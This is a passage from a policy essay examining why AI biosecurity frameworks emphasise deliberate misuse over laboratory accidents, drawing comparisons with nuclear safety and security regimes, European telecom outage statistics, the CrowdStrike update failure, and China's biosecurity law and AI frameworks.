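The order and the policy barely cover AI. Walsh and Gronvall explain that the 2024 policy, which the order cancelled, encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee AI models that could directly enable the design of a novel pathogen. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make a dangerous design in a laboratory. They cover part of Tom Inglesby's scenario, in which a scientist builds an AI-designed virus to test it, but only if the work involves federal money.

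Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

The Trump administration was willing to discuss laboratory accidents. It had published a web page blaming one for the pandemic and had ordered a halt to research to prevent another. Yet less than three months after the order, the biosecurity section of its AI Action Plan warned about "malicious actors" and did not address accidents. Fear of being associated with Donald Trump cannot explain the plan's focus on attackers, which weakens the argument that fear of the subject explains the focus on misuse in general.

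### Which came first

The focus on misuse also predates the dispute, so the dispute cannot have created it. It was well established in Washington by the late 1990s. Two of the policies that the July 2026 text replaces date from 2012 and 2014 and cover "dual use research of concern", a category that officials created mainly because others might misuse the results. Existential-risk researchers were also writing about engineered pandemics before 2020.

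Scientists and officials openly discussed laboratory accidents before 2020. In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronaviruses, and scientists argued about the risk of an escape for the next three years. The pause led to Gryphon's 2015 estimate of that risk, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie later used. Official attention to accidents continued after the origins dispute began, which suggests that the dispute did not silence people. In 2022, the White House asked an advisory board to review the rules on dangerous research. The board recommended wider oversight in 2023, and the 2024 policy adopted many of its recommendations. The order of 2025, the ban of 2026 and NIH's draft biosafety policy followed.

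AI policy is harder to date in this way because all of it is recent. The dispute was three years old when developers began to write thresholds, so it could have discouraged them from adding accidents to a list of dangers they had taken from others. Some of the virologists Walsh and Gronvall interviewed about AI in 2024 worried about the politicisation of science. But none of the emails, interviews and articles described here shows anyone leaving accidents out of an AI policy because of COVID-19, and CNAS and the Johns Hopkins centre wrote about AI and accidents during the same years without apparent difficulty.

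A comparison with Europe gives a little support to the idea that the dispute discouraged talk of accidents. The dispute has been most bitter in the United States, where the leading developers' thresholds leave accidents out, while the European Commission included "attacks or accidents" in its Code. But Europe and the United States regulate technology differently in many other ways, and the Code describes the danger mostly in terms of malicious actors. At most, the dispute may have given American companies one more reason to keep their older habit of leaving accidents out.

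## Safety and security in nuclear power and computing

AI biosecurity policy tends to leave out accidents, whereas the nuclear power industry concentrated on them for decades and strengthened its defences against sabotage mainly after 2001. Computing is closer to AI policy, because hackers get much of the attention even though ordinary faults cause some of the largest failures.

### Nuclear treaties after Chernobyl

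In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, and the accident led mainly to reforms inside the United States. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe, which led to treaties.

Five months after Chernobyl, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One committed countries to help each other after a nuclear accident. The other, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), took effect a month later. In 1991 an IAEA conference on nuclear safety concluded that national regulators should remain mainly responsible for enforcement. Governments adopted a broader treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996. NTI calls it "incentive-based", which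 means that countries accept safety rules and report to each other at review meetings on how well they follow them. The OECD NEA, an intergovernmental nuclear agency, lists 98 parties to the treaty.

Protection against theft and sabotage developed through a separate treaty. In 1972, the IAEA published recommendations on guarding nuclear material. The treaty, a convention on physical protection, took effect in 1987. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it focused on material in international transport. A country could follow it and still leave its power plants poorly guarded.

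NTI traces the amendment of the convention to the fear of large-scale terrorism that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the IAEA, the amendment extended the rules to nuclear facilities and to material used or stored within a country, and made sabotage of a facility an offence. Governments adopted it in July 2005, but it took effect only in May 2016. It needed approval from two thirds of the convention's parties, while the notification treaty needed only three countries, so the delay doesn't prove that governments cared less about sabotage. OECD NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* now lists 138 parties, more than the safety convention has.

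Some national rules changed faster. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* describes mock attacks that test the guards at American plants. Before 2001, each plant faced one about every eight years. Afterwards, the US regulator made the tests more realistic and held them about every three years.

INSAG, a group of experts that advises the IAEA on nuclear safety, also addressed safety before security. Its first report, in 1986, was about Chernobyl. Its first report devoted to the relationship between safety and security was its 24th, *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (IAEA, 2010). The group still considered the security regime "far less developed than the safety regime".

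### One operator responsible for both

INSAG's guidance gives the company that runs a plant the main responsibility for both safety and security, preferably under a single chain of management. A regulator sets and enforces the requirements, and licenses and inspects the plant. The company must tell the regulator about any event likely to affect safety or security. Many countries use the same regulator for both, and INSAG wants countries with two regulators to make them coordinate.

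The company's responsibility for security has a limit. The government, which has intelligence the company lacks, usually defines a "design basis threat", the kind of attack the plant must be able to resist. Police or soldiers are supposed to deal with anything worse.

Many features of a nuclear plant protect against both accidents and sabotage. The thick containment building keeps radioactive material in after an accident and makes it harder for attackers to reach the reactor. Engineers also install duplicate safety systems in case one breaks, so a saboteur has to disable several.

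Other features, most clearly doors and barriers, create conflicts between safety and security. A barrier that delays attackers until the police arrive can also delay the fire brigade or block an evacuation route. INSAG recommends that safety and security specialists look for a solution together and, if they cannot avoid the conflict, choose the option that minimises the overall risk to the public.

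That rule is sensible but hard to apply, because comparing the risk of a fire with the risk of an attack requires estimating how likely each is. INSAG notes that safety specialists often calculate such probabilities, but security specialists usually don't because the methods are difficult to apply to attackers.

As in laboratories, openness about accidents can conflict with secrecy about security. For example, a detailed safety analysis may list the failures most likely to cause a radioactive release, and that list would be useful to a saboteur.

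The IAEA has paid more attention to these conflicts since 2010. World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* reports that the agency used to publish its safety and security reports separately. Its safety and security advisers have since written a joint report, IAEA (2023), which notes that the 2011 Fukushima accident led to a broad re-examination of safety. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) gives regulators guidance on finding and managing such conflicts.

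### When more guards make a plant less secure

Security measures can also undermine security itself. After September 2001, many experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this in *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which gives three ways that extra guards could make a plant less secure:

- One of the new guards might secretly help an attacker. Sagan treats this as a "common-mode error", a single fault that defeats several layers of protection at once.
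- Each guard might do less because there are others to rely on.
- Managers might feel safer and take more risks.

The more guards a plant employs, the more likely it is that at least one would help an attacker. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a plant with 100 guards has about a 10% chance of employing at least one, and a plant with 200 has about an 18% chance. Whether the extra guards improve security depends on how much damage one insider can do and how much better a larger force fights.

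In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an effect is possible, but not that it has happened at a real plant. Sagan's argument is a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but it doesn't prove that adding them is a mistake.

The anthrax letters may be an example of the insider problem in biology. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked in the government's biodefence programme, sent them. The point about overconfidence could apply to AI companies. A company that trusts its safeguards against misuse may release a more capable biology model. Honest laboratories would then use the model to do more work, which would create more chances for accidents.

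### What causes telecom outages

Computer security usually means protection against hackers. American AI law has a similar emphasis. For example, California's SB 53 covers cyberattacks but generally not an outage that a model causes by mistake.

European telecom rules are broader. Companies must report any incident that significantly disrupts their service, whatever the cause, so an outage caused by a digger cutting a cable counts as a "security incident". National authorities then send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) analyses 188 incidents from 2024 and measures the damage in user hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the outage.

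| Cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost | User hours lost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 million | 4.8 million |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 million | 11.5 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 million | 24.2 million |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 million | 12.3 million |

Malicious actions caused only 8% of the incidents and about 11% of the lost user hours. Arson, cable cutting and cable theft, rather than hacking, account for almost all of those hours. Of the 1,930 incidents recorded since 2012, a similar share (6%) were malicious, and nearly half of those were denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic.

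A few very large outages, many of them caused by faulty software updates, can change whether malicious incidents or system failures do more damage on average in a given year. In 2024, the average malicious incident did about two and a half times as much damage as the average system failure, which fits the view that attacks are rarer but worse. In 2023, however, the average system failure caused about 36 million lost user hours, compared with about 13 million for the average malicious action.

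Attackers look considerably more important as a cause of incidents in ENISA's figures covering other sectors, such as energy, health and banking. These figures count an incident with several causes under each cause.

| Year | Malicious incidents | System failures | User hours lost to malicious actions | User hours lost to system failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 256 | 645 | 12,966 million | 11,419 million |
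| 2023 | 457 | 625 | 3,397 million | 3,492 million |
| 2024 | 466 | 753 | 805 million | 619 million |
| 2025 | 941 | 447 | 22 million | 187 million |

In 2022, attackers caused far fewer incidents than system failures did but more lost user hours, as someone worried about rare, severe attacks would expect. The pattern reversed in 2025, when malicious incidents were twice as common as system failures but caused less than an eighth as many lost user hours.

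The sudden increase in malicious incidents may not be real. In *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team, compares it to hospitals that had always treated mostly accident victims and then reported that half of their emergencies were due to violence. Anyone seeing those figures would ask whether the hospitals had changed how they counted. EU countries have been introducing new reporting rules at different times, and in Austria the incidents that organisations report voluntarily are much more likely to be malicious than those they must report. Lendl does not think the figures are fit for making decisions.

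Concern about attackers in computing is therefore not irrational, but the telecom figures give it little support. The wider figures depend heavily on the year and the reporting rules. A registry of accidents in AI-assisted biology would have the same problem if each country or funder set its own rules for what to count.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update to software that customers had bought to protect themselves from attackers. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that this was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but it caused major disruption at hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

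CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the failure happened. The company's software monitors computers for signs of an attack, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it new descriptions of what to look for. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of description with 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests and the first few updates accepted anything in the 21st field.

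One of the descriptions sent out on 19 July required a particular value in that field. The program looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list and crashed. It was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed with it. A separate checking tool had approved the update because it was also designed for 21 values.

Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, the number of computers online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

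The features that made the accident so large were there for security. The software runs in the kernel and starts early so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. CrowdStrike sends out new descriptions quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. But when an update reaches every customer at once, nobody can discover a fault on a few machines first. CrowdStrike has since added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It also now releases updates in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

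Microsoft's certification process did not prevent the failure either. CrowdStrike submits each new version of the program with the descriptions available at the time, but sends out new descriptions afterwards. The biosafety certificates that GovAI proposes could have the same weakness, because a laboratory may start riskier experiments after it qualifies.

The software may have prevented many attacks, so customers may have been better off with it despite the accident. But the accident shows that a security product needs its own safety testing. AI safeguards that divert questions about containment to a weaker model need it too.

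### Comparing these industries with AI and biology

The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI-assisted biology is that a nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, so a regulator can require the company that holds it to prevent both accidents and sabotage. In AI-assisted biology, the developer supplies the model, much as a software company might supply a nuclear plant, and another organisation runs the laboratory. Some private American laboratories also fall outside the binding biosafety rules.

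For ordinary laboratory work, even the comparison with a software supplier is loose. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers directly, whereas a chatbot's advice has no effect until someone acts on it. The comparison is much closer for automated laboratories, where a model may control the instruments. Updating the model in hundreds of these laboratories at once could introduce the same fault into all of them, so releasing updates in stages would make sense there too.

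Nuclear and telecom companies also have to report incidents to an authority that handles both accidents and attacks. AI developers can see users' conversations but not laboratory spills, and a laboratory has little reason to tell its AI supplier about an infection. Telecom rules define a reportable incident by the damage to the service and record the cause afterwards, whereas SB 53 counts a biological disaster only if a weapon is involved. A biological reporting rule could likewise cover all infections and releases, and record intent and any use of AI afterwards.

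Compulsory reporting would probably not reveal many near misses, though. Only one of the 188 telecom incidents in 2024 was a near miss, partly because the rules focus on outages. Confidential reporting, as in NIH's draft policy, might work better.

Governments could also borrow the design basis threat from nuclear security. AI developers currently choose their own threat models, but a government with access to intelligence could specify the attackers that developers should plan for. Nuclear engineers also plan for specified accidents, so the government could specify an accident too, such as an honest but inexperienced user infecting a colleague.

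The order of events may partly explain the difference in emphasis. Nuclear power had two famous accidents before governments made sabotage a priority. In biology, the Sverdlovsk leak came from a weapons programme, the anthrax letters were an attack, and the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. An undisputed laboratory accident on the scale of COVID-19 might have drawn more attention to biosafety, as Chernobyl did to nuclear safety.

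However, precautions do not always follow a disaster in the same field. The scientists at Asilomar agreed on principles of containment without one, and governments strengthened nuclear security after terrorists attacked other targets. Nuclear power and computing also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why an industry focuses on accidents or attacks.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on how much worse an attack could be than an accident. A saboteur and a careless operator at the same plant can release only the radioactive material that is there, so INSAG can reasonably presume that the acceptable risk is the same for both. In biology, an attacker may be able to choose a worse agent than a laboratory would release by accident, or use several. Nuclear plants are also large, few and easy to find, whereas someone can do dangerous biological work in a rented house.

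Telecom statistics are not enough to decide how biology should divide its effort between preventing accidents and preventing attacks, either. Outages are common enough to count every year, and nearly all end when engineers repair the fault. But pandemics are rare, and a virus can keep spreading after the laboratory has corrected its mistake. Even a complete record of minor laboratory accidents would therefore be weak evidence of whether an accident or an attack is more likely to cause the next pandemic.

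## Which explanation fits the record

Each explanation for the focus on misuse predicts something about other countries, institutions or periods. Some of these predictions overlap, so a correct prediction does not prove an explanation, though a failed one counts against it.

| Explanation | Prediction | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are the greater risk | The balance between attacks and accidents shifts when estimates of the two risks shift | Developers adjust misuse safeguards to new evidence, but nobody regularly estimates the risk of accidents |
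| Companies deal with what they can control | Bodies that fund or license laboratories address accidents, and AI companies do not | Mostly true in the United States and China, with some exceptions |
| The focus came from 1990s Washington | Countries without that history divide the subject differently | True of Chinese laboratory law but not of Chinese AI frameworks |
| People judge deliberate harm as worse | People everywhere concentrate on attackers | False of biosafety officers and of Chinese health officials after SARS |
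| The COVID-19 dispute made accidents hard to discuss | The focus on misuse sharpened after 2020 | The focus was already strong, and both countries tightened laboratory rules after 2020 |

### Risk estimates and control

AI developers respond to evidence about misuse, as Anthropic did when it tightened the safeguards on Opus 4 and later relaxed the classifier on Fable 5. But both changes were about deliberate misuse, so neither shows what a company would do if accidents turned out to be the greater danger.

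The timing also raises doubts. In 2015 Gryphon Scientific judged accidents and deliberate misuse about equally serious in research on dangerous viruses, yet developers' thresholds leave accidents out. Righetti's detailed forecast of AI-enabled attacks appeared two years after companies wrote their first biological thresholds, so it cannot have been the reason for them. The companies may still have had good informal reasons to think AI would help attackers most.

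Attention has sometimes followed an event rather than an estimate of risk. *Restricting the role of biosecurity* (Zmorzynska and Hunger, 2008) cites a study of American research funding between 1999 and 2004, a period that includes the anthrax letters. Funding for work on bacteria of security concern, such as those that cause anthrax and plague, rose about 25-fold, while funding for HIV and tuberculosis fell by 20%.

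The control explanation fits the record better. NIH and the select agent programme, which have power over laboratories, devote much of their effort to accidents, while AI companies devote very little. There are exceptions on both sides. OpenAI considers biosafety in at least one access programme, and the government's July 2026 research policy gives mostly security measures as its examples of safeguards. A more serious problem is that governments created many laboratory regulators to prevent accidents. Their attention to accidents may reflect this history as much as their powers, and the American evidence cannot separate the effects of the two.

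### China's biosecurity law

China is a good place to test the inheritance explanation because its interest in biosecurity grew out of disease. *The Importance of China as a Biosecurity Actor* (Barr, 2009) reports interviews with scientists and officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, who placed bioterrorism far down their list of priorities. One microbiologist said that SARS, the coronavirus epidemic of 2002–03, was as important to China as the attacks of 11 September 2001 were to the United States.

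Remembering a biological attack does not automatically lead a country to centre its policy on attackers. China suffered biological attacks far worse than any in American history. During the Second World War, a Japanese army unit dropped plague-infected fleas and spread anthrax, cholera and typhoid there, and is estimated to have killed hundreds of thousands of people. Chinese diplomats still mentioned these attacks at meetings on the Biological Weapons Convention, but Barr found that their 2008 statements on education and awareness were almost entirely about laboratory safety.

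SARS had more influence on the rules. *Chinese Biosafety Laws and Regulations* (Hu, Xiang and colleagues, 2014) reports that before the epidemic, China had only scattered measures on work with pathogens and no specific biosafety law. In 2004, staff at a Beijing institute moved SARS virus into an ordinary laboratory, wrongly believing it was inactive. Eight people caught the disease, one died, and officials quarantined more than 700.

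The *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), which took effect in April 2021, covers both accidents and attacks. Its chapter on laboratories requires containment that matches the danger of the organism, and it regulates waste and requires measures to prevent experimental animals from escaping. One article requires high-level laboratories to guard against "leakage, loss, theft and robbery". Another requires the same kind of emergency plan for the leak or theft of a dangerous microbe.

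The law also covers people whom American rules can miss. Laboratories that handle disease-causing microbes must get official approval or register, and companies must follow the same kind of rules as research institutes. If work at too low a containment level spreads disease, the laboratory's director loses the post. Private individuals may not set up such a laboratory or do such experiments, and those who do can be fined up to one million yuan. On paper, at least, the ban applies to the hobbyists in GovAI's "grey zone" whether or not they mean any harm.

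It is less clear how well the law works. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* found few details about enforcement in the law's opening chapters, and Barr had earlier described local enforcement of Chinese rules as uneven.

China's biosecurity law has a separate chapter on bioterrorism, and its definition of bioterrorism depends on intent. Chinese lawmakers therefore distinguished accidents from attacks but dealt with both in one system. They also put that system under the country's central national security leadership, so a country can treat biology as a security matter without leaving out accidents.

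### Chinese AI frameworks

Chinese AI policy looks much more like American AI policy than like this law, which suggests that national history doesn't determine how a country divides the subject.

The 2025 version of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework warned of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Companies' voluntary commitments have a similar emphasis. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes commitments that 17 leading companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. The July 2025 update calls for more assessment of the "abuse" of AI in frontier fields.

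The closest thing to an exception is AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory first published with Concordia AI, a social enterprise. The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. But its accident category is limited to mistakes by an AI system, or the people operating one, in safety-critical infrastructure. One could stretch that to include an AI-run laboratory with dangerous viruses, but it would not cover a technician who gets infected because AI has doubled the laboratory's workload.

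The accident category was also missing from the laboratory's model tests. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models for seven risks, all from the other three categories. The biology chapter describes four kinds of user, from novices with basic equipment at home to groups with hundreds of researchers, and treats all of them as potential attackers.

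In one of Shanghai AI Lab's biology tests, models look for errors in laboratory protocols. A model that does this well could save a beginner from a dangerous mistake, so the test could provide evidence about accidents as well as misuse. The lab counts a high score only as a warning, because the same skill could help someone make a weapon.

Other Chinese projects follow the same pattern. Concordia AI's monitoring platform, introduced in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, tracks 15 developers' models for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by Chinese and foreign experts, lists five broad areas of risk. The first is misuse and crime, and none is dedicated to accidents. However, the report's definition of an AI incident includes any event in which the use of AI indirectly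 causes physical injury, so a laboratory infection could qualify.

These frameworks count against the idea that each country's policy reflects its own past. They fit the control explanation better, because within one country the officials who license laboratories write about waste water and escaped animals, while the organisations that build and test AI models write about misuse.

However, the Chinese frameworks may have inherited the focus from AI researchers abroad. Shanghai AI Lab's introduction cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR. The biology chapter takes its list of attackers from an earlier study, and its account of the steps towards a weapon partly from the Frontier Model Forum, the American developers' industry body. Chinese researchers could adopt a threat model that was already standard in their field without sharing Washington's memories of the 1990s. The citations show where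 they found their categories, but they might have chosen similar ones anyway because they, too, work on AI models rather than in biology labs.

### Recommendations from several countries

In December 2025, 14 organisations from China, the United States, Europe, Russia, India and elsewhere endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). The endorsers included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Tianjin University's biosafety centre. INHR and CNAS jointly run the talks that led to the document. The talks mainly concern military AI, and their participants include retired generals and diplomats.

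The recommendations list both "misuse" and "unintended consequences" as dangers, and call for governments to distinguish biosafety risks from biosecurity risks. They also advise people testing AI models not to make a dangerous design in the laboratory just to see whether it works, which is a precaution against accidents. But none of the 20 recommendations calls for checks on laboratory containment or reports of laboratory accidents.

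The glossary suggests one reason. It gives the usual definition of biosafety, then says that "in the context of AI" the term includes measures against hallucinations and misaligned outputs. This moves attention from the laboratory to the model. A government could follow the advice by making chatbots more accurate without ever asking whether newcomers were working safely.

Most of these organisations work on biosecurity, biology or AI policy, and people who disagreed with the document presumably did not endorse it, so it is weak evidence about national attitudes. It does show that specialists from countries with very different histories can agree on a text that is much more about dangerous model capabilities than about ordinary laboratory practice.

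### One word for safety and security

Language could also affect how a country divides the subject. Zmorzynska and Hunger point out that "biosafety" and "biosecurity" translate into the same word in Chinese, French, German and Russian. An official writing in one of these languages might find it natural to put accidents and attacks in one law.

In China, Barr explains, *shengwu anquan* meant biosafety, and specialists had coined a separate term, *shengwu anbao*, for biosecurity. Many of the people he interviewed did not know the new term, and those who did often used it to mean safety. A 141-page booklet for Beijing hospital laboratories discussed only *shengwu anquan* and disease control.

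The 2021 law uses the older term, *shengwu anquan*, in its title and applies it to everything from laboratory waste to bioterrorism. The official English title translates the term as "Biosecurity", while a machine translation on a US government website is titled *Biosafety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) and switches between the two words. The scholarly article *China's evolving biosafety/biosecurity legislations* uses both.

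A shared word may have made a combined law easier to write, but it did not lead Chinese AI developers to cover laboratory accidents. Having separate words for biosafety and biosecurity does not guarantee a clear distinction either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) uses "biosafety" in its title but describes the danger of misuse. Anyone comparing countries' policies therefore has to look at what the policies require, because their titles can mislead.

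### Before and after 2020

According to Zmorzynska and Hunger, the word "biosecurity" was unheard of before 1995 and became common after the 2001 anthrax letters. In 2008, more than a decade before COVID-19, they worried that putting ordinary health work under a security label would make it more secretive and divert money from everyday diseases.

China is a harder test of the COVID-19 explanation. If the origins dispute made laboratory accidents too sensitive to discuss, the effect should have been strongest in the country accused of having one. Yet China's legislature adopted a law with a full chapter on laboratory safety in October 2020. NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* shows that the law was on the legislature's plan for 2019, so it was not simply a response to the accusation, although the pandemic made it more urgent.

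A government can regulate its laboratories and still refuse to discuss a particular accident, and WHO's advisers have complained that China withheld information about Wuhan. The dispute over Covid-19's origins may also have hurt cooperation. *Amid tensions over Covid-19 origins, China and the world need to cooperate*, a commentary in the South China Morning Post, describes Chinese scientists' fear that they have less and less room to work normally with foreigners on biosafety. So the dispute probably made accidents harder to discuss across borders, without stopping either country from making rules about them.

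### Disagreements that more facts would not settle

Suppose everyone agreed that, in any year, a laboratory escape has a 1 in 200 chance of starting a pandemic that kills a million people, and an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a billion. With these invented numbers, escapes would kill an average of 5,000 people a year and attacks 10,000.

Someone who ranks risks by average deaths would put attacks first. A sceptic might answer that nobody can distinguish a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance, and that at the lower figure attacks would kill only 1,000 people a year on average. Someone worried about human extinction might still put attacks first, because a disaster on that scale could also threaten all future generations. Better data on laboratory infections would not resolve this disagreement over how much weight to give extreme and very uncertain outcomes.

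Expert groups have prioritized different harms. INHR's recommendations put harms with "global impact" first and deliberately leave smaller ones aside. The World Internet Conference calls misuse, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing concerns, largely because they have already done damage, and says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. It still wants models tested for catastrophic dangers before companies deploy them.

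People also disagree about whether to work on the largest risk or on the one they can reduce most. In the earlier invented case, attacks kill an average of 20,000 people a year and escapes kill 5,000. If $10 million could prevent either 1% of the deaths from attacks (200 a year) or 10% of the deaths from escapes (500 a year), spending it on escapes would save more lives, even though they are the smaller risk. Spending it on attacks would save more only if it could prevent more than 2.5% of the deaths from attacks.

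This distinction explains why Esvelt and GovAI can seem to disagree more than they do. Esvelt argues about which danger is larger and GovAI about where extra effort would help most, so they could both be right. The best use of extra effort could also change over time, because each further improvement in preventing accidents would cost more once the cheapest measures, such as basic training, were in place.

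Specialists already reason this way about misuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting where participants thought the most practical measures lay outside the AI models, in areas such as DNA screening and supply chains. They chose these areas because they could make a difference there, whatever share of the danger came from the models. The same reasoning could lead a funder to laboratory safety, but nobody has good figures for how many deaths a given sum would prevent in either field. Some participants favoured "no-regret" measures such as early detection, which are useful in many situations, so people who disagree about attacks and accidents can support them together.

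### Why several explanations can be true

The explanations are fairly compatible because they concern different stages. The fears of the 1990s may explain why institutions were ready to ask what AI could do for a terrorist. The size of the worst possible attack may explain why AI companies took the question seriously. Companies' limited control over laboratories helps explain why they built classifiers and identity checks, and the tendency to judge deliberate harm more harshly than accidental harm may have made all of this easier to defend.

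The causes can also strengthen one another. Concern about attackers brought in money for misuse tests, the tests produced evidence about misuse, and that evidence made further work on misuse look better supported than work on accidents. Someone who came to the subject later would think the focus had followed the evidence, although the earlier concern had influenced which evidence people collected.

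Because several causes contributed to the focus on malicious misuse, removing one might change little. If the COVID-19 dispute had never happened, companies would still have had a ready-made set of threat models and few ways to see what happens inside laboratories. This makes it very hard to say how much of the focus any single cause explains.

Explaining where a belief came from also does not show that it is wrong. Even if a company copied its concern about bioterrorism from others without much thought, bioterrorism might still be the greatest biological danger its models create.
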